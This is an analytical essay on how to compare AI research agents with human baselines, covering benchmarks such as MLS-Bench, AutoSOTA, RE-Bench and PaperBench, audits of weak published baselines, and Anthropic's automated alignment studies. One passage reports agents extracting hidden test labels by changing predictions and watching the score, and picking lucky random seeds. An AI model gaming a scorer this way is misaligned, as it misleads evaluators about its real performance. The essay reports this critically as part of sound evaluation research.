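Counting wins also treats original and copied methods the same. Experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. When each submission's code was compared with the human code, submissions that resembled better human methods tended to score higher, most clearly for the three weakest models. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why a new component should help.

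Much of the remaining success comes from tuning. Some models tested on MLS-Bench, especially the weaker ones, did better when asked to optimise an existing method than when asked for a new one. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the most common method, and spent its effort on the data and settings. Without MLS-Bench's limit on model size, some agents beat the best human method just by making the model bigger.

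Giving agents more freedom didn't help much in two MLS-Bench experiments. In the first, agents could divide a fixed amount of computing between small tests and large ones, as researchers do when they develop language models. Four of the five did worse than under the standard rules. In the second, an evolutionary search kept or improved its scores on two visible settings but got worse on a hidden third, a decline that a benchmark with only one test set would have missed.

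Tuning still has value, and people also set records by tuning. But evaluators can make a win much easier to interpret by reporting how many runs achieved it, whether the method already existed, and how well the human method does with the same changes. For the first SICK task, that last comparison would mean adding the agent's second model to the published recipe and combining the two in the same way. The agent did almost exactly this, so little of its lead would probably remain.

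## How strong published results are as baselines

Beating a weak published result shows less about an agent than beating a strong one, but the two wins look the same on a benchmark. Researchers can check how strong a result is by rerunning the published method alongside properly tuned older methods. When they have done this in several fields, the older methods have often matched or beaten the newer ones.

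### What happened when researchers reran published methods

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles to users. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 deep-learning methods for this task from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked the original researchers for any missing code or data, waited 30 days, and were able to reproduce seven methods. They compared those seven with simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked. They gave each simple method 35 rounds of automatic tuning and ran the deep-learning methods with the settings reported as best in the original papers.

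The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat them, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In the worst case, a neural network put the right item in its top five 42% of the time on the Epinions dataset, while a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, did so 54% of the time. The original paper hadn't made that comparison. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

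Metric learning has a similar history. It trains a model to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photo of a bird finds others of the same species. Researchers often claimed that their new methods more than doubled the performance of decade-old ones. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retuned 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, giving each the same network and 50 rounds of tuning that didn't use the test data. On a set of bird photos, a method from 2006 scored highest, returning a correct match first 68.1% of the time. On two other datasets, the best newer methods led it by only three to four percentage points.

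Musgrave and colleagues trace some of the low scores for the old methods to a 2016 paper whose code used only a small fraction of the image pairs available at each training step and had one setting about ten times too high. Later papers copied the scores instead of rerunning the old methods. Checking a copied number against its source, as AIRS-Bench did, wouldn't catch this kind of mistake, because the two numbers match.

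One audit, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017), compared three designs for models that predict the next word in a text. People invented two of the designs, and an automated search through thousands of candidates found the third, NAS. The scores below are perplexities (lower is better) on a standard set of news text for models of roughly equal size.

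| Design | Published score | Score after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (people, 1997) | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network (people, 2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (automated search, 2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The machine's design, NAS, had the best published score of the three, but after retuning it lost to the LSTM, a human design that was 20 years old. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 is larger than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference. The retuned LSTM also beat the published score of 62.4 for a version of NAS with more than twice as many parameters. Melis and colleagues couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that earlier researchers had tuned their own new designs harder than the old ones.

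The largest of these audits covers machine-learning programs meant to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared speeds. Of these, 76 claimed to beat a standard solver, and 60 of the 76 used a weak baseline.

Many of the 60 papers compared a rough machine-learning solution with a standard solver set to much higher accuracy. The same solver could run hundreds of times faster at lower accuracy, so a large speedup in these comparisons may only reflect the difference in accuracy. Other papers picked a slow solver when much faster ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver outperformed the machine-learning solution in seven. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to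 report smaller gains. An unusually large lead over a human baseline is therefore a reason to check the baseline more carefully.

These failure rates probably don't apply to machine learning as a whole. People tend to audit fields they already distrust, and McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems for their ten reruns. But many of the papers had passed review at leading conferences, so publication is little protection against a weak baseline.

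Agents may make such audits easier. In *ReproBridge* (2026), four models attempt 1,029 tasks from 36 papers, with up to 24 hours per paper, and an AI auditor traces each reported number back to the script that produced it. In *RECLAIM* (2026), an agent gets one paper's central claim and a limited computing budget, and must reproduce the claim with the smallest meaningful experiment. Both test whether a result can be reproduced, not whether it is strong. For example, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reproduced all seven neural methods, then showed that simple methods could often beat most of them.

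### Agents that improve on published papers

If published methods are often poorly tuned, an agent should be able to improve many of them quickly. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoSOTA* with a system that takes a recent conference paper, gets its code running and then tries to raise its main score. They started with 2,347 papers that had usable public code and tried 745. After dropping papers whose code wouldn't install or needed more than four GPU-hours per run, they had 125. The system improved on 105 of them and took about five hours per paper.

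The 84% success rate therefore applies to papers that need little compute and have working code. In their summary, Li and colleagues report an average improvement of nearly 10%, but the 105 gains they list average about 7.5%, with a median of 2.7%, and 23 are below 1%. They attribute 64 of the gains to changes to the algorithm and 41 to parameter tuning. The other 20 papers yielded no valid improvement.

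A "change to the algorithm" can be modest. One paper introduced a model that predicts how mutations affect the binding between proteins. Its code repository also contained predictions from FoldX, an older physics-based program. The agent fixed a formatting error that had kept many predictions in the two sets from being matched, then averaged the sets with weights of 60% and 40%. The correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.490 to 0.566. That improvement is useful to a biologist, and the researchers could probably have made it in an afternoon. But they were presenting a new model, and averaging its predictions with FoldX's would have made it harder to see how good the new model was.

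The system runs the paper's evaluation after each change, keeps the best version and reports that version's result on the same evaluation. Its rules forbid training on test data, changing the scoring code and making up predictions. The rules don't prevent it from choosing a version that happens to suit the test set, so some of the smaller gains might disappear on new data.

### A baseline with 200,000 GPU-hours behind it

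Few human baselines have as much documented effort behind them as the one Hugging Face used to test an agent on choosing training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, had to find the best mixture of datasets for a small model that answers questions about images. It could not change the model, training code or length of training. With a budget of 11,000 H100 GPU-hours, the agent trained 19 models on different mixtures, and the best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%.

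The baseline was FineVision, a collection of 185 datasets. Five of the company's researchers had spent months building it and optimising its mixture, using more than 200,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The agent appears to have beaten them with about a twentieth of the computing power, but that comparison may be misleading.

But the agent started from the finished collection, so it benefited from those 200,000 hours too. The human mixture was also very simple. The researchers had shuffled all the datasets together, which was the strongest mixture they had found. They valued the collection's size because it let them train for longer than they could on competing datasets. The agent did well on a narrower problem than the researchers had. It only had to find the best mixture for a shorter run, which used about half of the data.

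The agent also knew in detail the ten benchmarks that Hugging Face used to pick and score the winner. It read all 2,114 questions in one part of a benchmark and found that most were about recognising people, artworks, landmarks or text. It then designed a mixture with 12% general questions about images instead of 22%. The winning model beat the baseline on all ten benchmarks, so its lead is unlikely to be luck, but it might be smaller on benchmarks the agent hadn't seen. The choice of winner also depended on the averaging formula, because the fifth model scored highest on Hugging Face's average and the eleventh scored highest on the agent's own.

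An error in the scoring program nearly hid some of the progress. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the fifth model initially scored 64.6% and the baseline 69.2%. The agent found that the program rejected correct answers if a blank line and an explanation followed the letter. After the fix, the fifth model led the baseline, 77.6% to 76.0%.

### Biases that favour the agent

These cases show several ways in which a published score can be easier to beat than people who were really trying:

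- **Little tuning, or a method that is out of date.** *AutoSOTA* raised the speed of a text-generation method called FR-Spec from 675 to 765 tokens per second. The largest part of the gain came from removing a bug in the authors' code. Measured against the corrected code, the agent's lead of 13% would be much smaller.
- **Authors who wanted to explain something.** Another of the 105 papers uses word associations to compare the moral values of people and language models. The agent raised one of its correlations from 0.458 to 0.497, partly by replacing a single smoothing step with six, each with its own strength. This counts as a win of 8.6%, but the authors were studying moral values and had little reason to chase that correlation.
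- **Later tools and papers.** In 2014, a two-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4. Melis and colleagues got 59.6 from one of the same size and depth in 2017, with the help of techniques published in 2016. An agent that reached 60 in 2017 would have beaten the researchers of 2014 by 18 points and lost to those of its own year.
- **More attempts at the same metric.** One of *AutoSOTA*'s new records is an improvement of 0.02%. If the agent tried many versions and the authors only a few, a gain that small may be due to chance, and the fair verdict would be a tie.

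### Biases that favour the humans

Published results can also be unfairly hard to beat, because the human teams may have had months of work and far more computing power. On a dataset of Wikipedia text, Melis and colleagues retuned models and reached 1.30 bits per character (lower is again better), short of the published best of 1.27. They had trained for only about a tenth as long as the team that held the record, which they think is the most likely reason for the shortfall. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the retuning had failed.

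Journals and conferences also prefer positive results. Only four of the 82 papers on fluid equations reported that machine learning did worse than the standard solver, and McGreivy and Hakim argue that many failures went unreported. Selective publication inflates the best published score even if everyone is honest. Suppose five teams test methods that are all truly 90% accurate, with random errors of about one percentage point, and only the team with the highest score publishes. The published score will be about 91.2% on average. An agent whose method is truly 90.5% accurate would appear to do worse, although its method is better than all five.

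Some researchers tune on the public test set. According to Musgrave and colleagues, most metric-learning papers had no separate validation data, and researchers often measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value. The Hugging Face agent found that on ScienceQA, a single model's score varied between late stages of training with a standard deviation of about 6% of the baseline's score. If those variations were independent, reporting the best of five stages would add about 7% without any improvement in the method. An agent that has to submit one model to a hidden test can't do this, so it could score below an inflated baseline even if its method is just as good.

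Finally, the published score may not be reproducible. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues couldn't reproduce 11 of the first 18 papers they examined, mostly because they couldn't get working code or the data. Sometimes the code contains a step that the paper leaves out. The code for one 2019 metric-learning paper froze part of the network during training, which added two percentage points on the bird photos, but the paper didn't mention it. An agent that followed the paper exactly would have scored two points lower, and the gap would have looked like poor engineering.

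Rerunning a paper's code can also produce a better score than the paper reports. In *AutoSOTA*, a method for predicting share prices had a published error of 17.41, but rerunning its original code gave 17.13. An agent with an error of 17.2 would therefore beat the published result but not the rerun. *AutoSOTA* reduced the error to 14.10, which is 19.0% below the published figure and 17.7% below the rerun.

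These biases don't cancel out predictably, because their sizes differ from paper to paper and usually nobody has measured them. Rerunning the human method on the agent's hardware, with the same tuning budget and a fresh test set, removes several of them, but it doesn't show what the original researchers would have done if they had been aiming for the highest score.

### Arguing that a baseline is strong

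Developers who build their own human baseline have to persuade readers that they didn't make it easy to beat. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a serious attempt to do so in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their company, Weco AI, built AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent and keeps the versions that score highest on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The human baseline is the agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years and use in production.

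To show that this agent is strong, Srikanth and colleagues ran it on FML-Bench, the 18 research tasks mentioned earlier, where it scored higher than six other agents that the benchmark's builders had tested. This is better evidence than most developers offer, because outsiders chose the tasks and ran the competing agents. Srikanth and colleagues concede that the leading agents' scores differ little compared with the noise. They also left out the benchmark builders' own agent, because they wanted competitors developed independently of the benchmark.

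They then compared their agents on FML-Bench and three other benchmarks that were not used in the rewriting. On each benchmark, all agents used the same language model and had the same limits. The starting agent is a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Agent | FML-Bench | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
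| Starting agent | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Human-built agent | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| Final rewritten agent | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |

On FML-Bench, where the human-built agent has proved strong, the rewritten agent's lead is well within the margin of error. Its clearest lead is on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, but the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down one, so two years of engineering had brought no measurable benefit on those problems. The win shows that the rewriting worked, since the final agent also beat its own starting point by a wide margin. It is much weaker evidence that the system can outdo good engineers working on that kind of problem.

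The weather result is also hard to interpret, because it comes from a single task with three runs per agent, and the human-built agent's runs varied greatly. The rewritten agent found nearly the same good solution every time, so its advantage may be mostly reliability.

The human-built agent also has to work as a product, with features that customers rely on. The rewriting system didn't have to preserve these features, and Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that its agents would be harder to deploy. A more convincing defence would show that the baseline is strong on every benchmark where researchers claim the agent beat it, and that the baseline's builders had the same goal.

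### The case for using the published best anyway

A common defence of published baselines is that they show what the field had actually achieved. Researchers were free to do better, and a new record would have earned them a publication. If an agent beats the record, it doesn't matter much why the old one was low. Someone who needs a faster text generator can use *AutoSOTA*'s version of FR-Spec today, whether or not the original authors could have fixed the bug.

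This is a good argument that the agent advanced the record, provided the comparison is fair. One of *AutoSOTA*'s biggest gains shows how it can be unfair. The original method plans delivery routes and is scored by how much longer its routes are than the best possible ones, as a percentage. The agent cut this from 0.914% to 0.444%, a 51% improvement. But the computing time rose from about 3.7 seconds to 103, so the agent did not set a record for routes planned in under four seconds. McGreivy and Hakim would reject this comparison because they require either equal accuracy or equal time. Part of the gain came from solving 128 mirrored or rotated versions of each problem instead of eight, which the original program could also have done with more time.

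Beating a published result doesn't by itself show that an agent beats what researchers could do with the same resources. A published result is a good guide to what they could do only if people had already tried hard to improve on it. The groups in the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest had tried hard, but in recommender systems people could often beat newly published methods just by tuning older ones.

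The comparison can be defended because neglect is part of how human research works. Researchers get bored, run out of money and move on to the next paper, so an agent that tunes the methods they left behind has a real advantage over them. That advantage may be the most important thing *AutoSOTA* shows, because few laboratories would pay people to go back and retune the methods from 105 papers.

But that is an advantage in cost and patience, and measuring it requires a comparison with what people would achieve for the same cost, which a published score doesn't provide. Li and colleagues didn't ask the original researchers to work on their methods for another five hours. Hugging Face didn't give its five researchers another 11,000 GPU-hours to find a mixture for the shorter run. They might have gained one point, or four, or more than the agent did.

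By the same reasoning, it can be unfair to criticize an agent for failing to improve on a published result. *AutoSOTA* found no valid improvement for 20 papers, but this doesn't show that a person would have found one in five hours.

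## Trials against recruited researchers

Evaluators can recruit researchers to find out what people achieve when given the same task, tools and time as the agent. People and agents start from the same code on the same kind of computer, and evaluators score both in the same way after a fixed number of hours.

### The same task and the same clock

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is the best-known trial of this kind. Its 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven tasks, such as speeding up a graphics processor (GPU) program. About 82% of attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat METR's reference solution.

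Agents did better than the experts under short time limits, but the experts gained more from extra time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped them most while the experts were still reading the code.

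METR's 32-hour human score is the best result from several experts' separate attempts, and none of them worked on a task for 32 hours. One expert might find an approach the others miss, whereas repeated runs of one model are more likely to fail in the same way. The score is therefore better evidence of how a small group of experts performs than of what one expert could do in 32 hours.

In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), the task was to reproduce the main results of a machine-learning paper without the paper's original code. The score was the share of a detailed checklist that the work satisfied. OpenAI recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On a subset of three papers, they scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for an agent running OpenAI's o1. The agent led early on, and people overtook it after about 24 hours of work. The human score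 is the best of three attempts at each paper, so a typical attempt would have scored lower.

### Where newer models stand

Both results are out of date because the agents ran models from 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that current public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On tasks whose answers a computer can check, the best models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours of skilled human work, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An old result in which people pulled ahead after eight hours is therefore no guide to how they would do against a current agent.

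People still do better than models at some work that requires judgement. In one of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

These comparisons also have less measured human data for longer tasks. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing experts on RE-Bench and other tasks, most of which took eight hours or less. It later added longer tasks, but according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

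Cost is probably a large part of the reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Anthropic's two 2026 studies used far less human work. One relied on two of its own authors, and the other on written proposals from paid outside researchers.

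### Nine agents and two of the authors

The weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and picks the one people prefer. The weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and the researcher has to train the strong model to do the task well despite them. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

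For the human baseline, two authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the strong model on all the weak model's labels;
- training it only on the labels the weak model was confident about;
- drawing on the strong model's own judgements instead of outside labels;
- training the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge.

The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23.

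The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion from the researchers, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In five days they used 800 agent-hours, spent about $18,000 on computing and model use, and reached 0.97.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, and relies more on the weak labels that agree with this pattern. It then adjusts the model to be confident and to give the same verdict when the two chatbot answers swap places, and combines the predictions of 16 trained copies. The four human-tuned methods are all much simpler.

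Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks: judging whether solutions to maths problems and pieces of code were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

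The gain disappeared when the researchers adapted one method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely by asking for a one-letter answer. Nobody has yet shown that the agents' ideas work at scale, but a single attempt with one method is too little evidence to conclude that they don't.

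### Ideas, effort and access to the scorer

The agents beat the human baseline by 0.74. They had new ideas, far more hours and unlimited access to the scorer. The study wasn't designed to measure how much each contributed, though some of its other results give a rough indication.

A second team of nine agents that got no directions from the researchers soon converged on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic, it scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The assigned directions therefore seem to account for at least 0.28 of the first team's 0.74 lead over the baseline, although some of that could be luck because there was only one team in each condition. People supplied those directions, so "nine agents against two humans" understates the human contribution to the first team's 0.97.

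Effort is harder to compare. If both authors worked eight hours a day for all seven days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The costs may have been similar. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing costs. The agents' advantage was making far more attempts for a similar sum.

Those attempts also let the agents test ideas that a person might have skipped. Wen and colleagues write that many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents. A researcher with a week has to guess which ideas are promising, and a wrong guess can rule out a good method without a trial. Agents with hundreds of hours can rely less on that judgement.

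Some of the successful ideas were close to what the humans had tried. One of the agents' simplest methods, which scored 0.68, trains first on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then on all the data at a lower learning rate. The human baseline included training on confident labels, so this method adds little more than a second stage. A researcher free to modify the old methods could plausibly have found it, which suggests that 0.23 was well below what people could have achieved in a week.

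The agents could also have gained from lucky scores. Some trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a training run), kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. If PGR had a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, choosing the best of 100 would add about 0.13. Repeating this over several generations could add more.

Agents also extracted test labels for the five examples they were least sure about, by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On a test of 1,000 examples, five labels would add at most half a percentage point of accuracy, so this trick is more a warning than an explanation of the result. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

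The maths result is the best evidence that the lead was mostly real. The winning method was developed on chat data, so luck with the chat labels can't explain its score of 0.94 on maths, where most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. The code result is less reassuring, since the lead was only about a third as large as on chat. That could be because the method suits code less well, because the chat score was inflated, or both.

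Access to the scorer therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap, and the assigned directions explain a larger part. The rest is difficult to divide between ideas and effort, because the agents found their ideas by trying so many. A new experiment could help separate the two. Agents could spend 800 hours tuning only the four earlier methods, which would show how much they gain from effort alone. People could spend a week inventing methods with access to the same scorer, and a new test set could then rank everything both groups produced.

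### Twenty-eight researchers and 150 methods

In their August study, Chen and colleagues did ask people for new ideas. The task was to train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

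The human ideas came from 28 researchers recruited through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert workers. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. A second expert reviewed each proposal, and the study's team then implemented it and trained the model with three random seeds.

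The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model hadn't lost too much general ability.

Those zeros don't necessarily mean the ideas were bad. An idea gets zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark or if training damages the model, and a researcher could often fix the damage by training more gently. The best human proposal on deception included this remedy and listed its settings as starting values to tune. Agents could read the scores of a failed first version and adjust it, but the human researchers never saw any scores.

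The agents' lead on Deception also depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, six researchers closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 82% in one run and 85% across several. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. If each researcher submitted one idea, the other five averaged only about 10% to 12%. The agents' figure is the best of more than 150 attempts, so the best human proposal is a closer counterpart than the average, although it was the best of only six.

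The two best methods for reducing deception were also very similar. Both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using the model's own answers as targets. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods rather than simply contradict people.

Another part of the study suggests that the agents won mainly by testing and revising. Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the 30 human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas were about as good a starting point as the agents' own once agents could refine them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because agents could abandon a human idea after a fair try, and both groups had read the same survey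 of earlier research. But if the human ideas had been much worse, those runs should at least have started at a disadvantage.

Human directions helped a lot in April but, surprisingly, not at all in August. The August agents ran a newer model and began with a literature survey, which may have provided the variety that previously came from assigned directions. In one run without the survey, the score on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Giving five agents five different human ideas widened the search at first, but after about 20 attempts the agents had again converged on similar methods.

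AI judges also rated the originality of the ideas, and neither side scored especially high. The agents' winning methods for flattery and power-seeking scored 39 and 42 out of 100, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41.

### Results on tests the agents hadn't optimised

For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure.

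Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team optimised for a single benchmark on hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that it hadn't seen, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

These are good results for the agents, but they compare the agents' methods with an untrained model. The comparison with human researchers uses the benchmarks that the agents had spent up to two days optimising for. The researchers also knew which benchmarks these were, but had no scores to work from.

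A lead on those benchmarks may not carry over to Petri. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, so much of the benchmark gain between the two methods brought no measurable improvement in the audit. On hidden instructions, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. If the best human idea on deception is close to the agents' best, an audit might show no difference between them.

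The check on general ability is also rather loose, since a method fails the check only if a score drops by more than about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them.

Chen and colleagues are open about most of these problems. They write that "we do not treat this as a direct comparison" because people couldn't revise their ideas. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and motivation. They see the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. That is a more careful claim than the study's own opening summary, which says the researchers' methods "underperform the best AAR methods". (AAR stands for automated alignment researcher.)

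Chen and colleagues also compared an agent with human work by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples, but it was optimising for the audit that produced its score, while Anthropic's training had to prepare a product for a wide range of uses.

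### Four human sides compared

"Human researchers" meant something different in each of these trials.

| | RE-Bench | PaperBench | Weak-to-strong study | August study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Expertise | Machine-learning professionals and graduate students | Machine-learning PhDs, finished or in progress | Authors of the study | At least a year in AI safety and a relevant paper |
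| Time | 8 hours per attempt | 48 hours of work | 7 days | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Feedback | Scores during most tasks | Results of their own code | Results of each tuning run | None |
| Tools | Same starting code and hardware as the agents | One GPU and AI assistants | Code for four earlier methods | AI only for finding papers and writing up |
| Aim and pay | A high score, for about $1,855 per attempt on average | Reproducing a paper's results | A baseline for their own paper | A written proposal, at $150 an hour |

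RE-Bench and PaperBench gave people and agents nearly the same job, but the two Anthropic studies gave them different jobs. In the weak-to-strong study, people tuned old methods while agents looked for new ones, and in the August study, people wrote proposals while agents ran experiments.

The number of researchers recruited matters because their results vary so much. On deception, one human idea seems to have performed several times as well as the average of the others. An evaluator who recruited two of those six researchers at random would have had a one-in-three chance of including the best. The weak-to-strong baseline comes from two people, and the study doesn't show whether another pair would have reached 0.15 or 0.50.

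Participants' motivation also differed between the studies. METR paid participants partly according to how well they did. The researchers in the August study had to satisfy a reviewer, which encourages sound and complete proposals but not necessarily the ones most likely to score highly. The two authors in the weak-to-strong study presumably cared about the problem, but a stronger baseline would have made their agents look less impressive.

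### What an equal comparison would need

Researchers would first need the chance to fail and try again. In the August study, that would mean giving them the same scorer, GPU and 30-minute training limit as the agents, and letting them revise their methods until the budget ran out.

Evaluators would then have to decide whether to match money or hours, and the choice could determine the result. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours. At roughly $4 an hour for the model, that comes to $960, not counting GPUs. At $150 an hour, $960 buys 6.4 hours of a researcher's time, while 240 hours would take a researcher six full-time weeks and cost $36,000.

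| What evaluators match | Agents | One researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Money, excluding GPUs | $960 | 6.4 hours |
| Working hours | 240 | 240 hours, or $36,000 |
| Time on the calendar | 2 days | About 16 hours, or $2,400 |

The first row matters most to a laboratory deciding how to spend its money, and the second to someone asking whether agents are better at research regardless of price. Evaluators who run people and agents at several budgets, as METR did, don't have to choose between the two in advance. They can also calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement.

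Agents and humans should also get the same number of attempts, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky result. Evaluators can't fairly compare the best of 150 agent methods with the average of six human ideas, or even the best of six. Chen and colleagues could make a fairer comparison without recruiting anyone by comparing the human ideas with each agent's first method, which also came before that agent had any feedback of its own. With five agents on each of seven failures, there should be 35 first methods to compare with the 30 human ideas. This would compare the quality of untested proposals, and the later methods would show how much agents gain from testing.

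Researchers should then run the winning human and agent methods on the same new test. For the August study, this would mean running the best human ideas on the hidden benchmarks and through Petri, which would take little work because the code already exists.

It would also help if the people responsible for the human score had no stake in the agent. An outside group could recruit the researchers and pay them more for better results. The researchers would need time to get used to the code before the timed trial, or a short trial would mostly measure how quickly they can read it.

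### Whether the humans may use AI

Banning the human participants from using AI makes the comparison easy to interpret, but many researchers now work with AI. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and that the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. A ban would test people without tools they rely on, and some would be out of practice at working without them.

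If recruited researchers may use any AI, one could run the same agents they are being compared with and submit the output. The trial would then measure whether a person adds anything to the agents. That is useful to know, but a tie would not show that the agents match an unaided expert.

The rules on AI use in these trials fall between the two extremes. PaperBench let people use assistants such as ChatGPT, which in early 2025 could help with code but couldn't do the whole task. In the August study, people could use AI to find papers and write up their proposal, but the idea had to be their own. That restriction makes sense if the aim is to compare ideas, but it is hard for evaluators to check because a conversation that starts as a literature search can easily produce a research idea.

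AI use also makes human time harder to measure. Many developers now run several agents at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a researcher supervises four agents for an hour while writing a paper on something else, it isn't clear whether the task took one hour, four hours or a few minutes. Counting the money spent on people, models and computing is more reliable, because each agent adds to the cost.

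Chan and colleagues recommend comparing people without agents, agents alone, and people working with agents. This comparison would be most informative if all three groups had the same total budget. If the mixed group did no better than agents alone, paying for human time would have brought no benefit on that task. The mixed group could also do worse, since money spent on a researcher isn't available for experiments, and a person can steer agents away from a method that would have worked.

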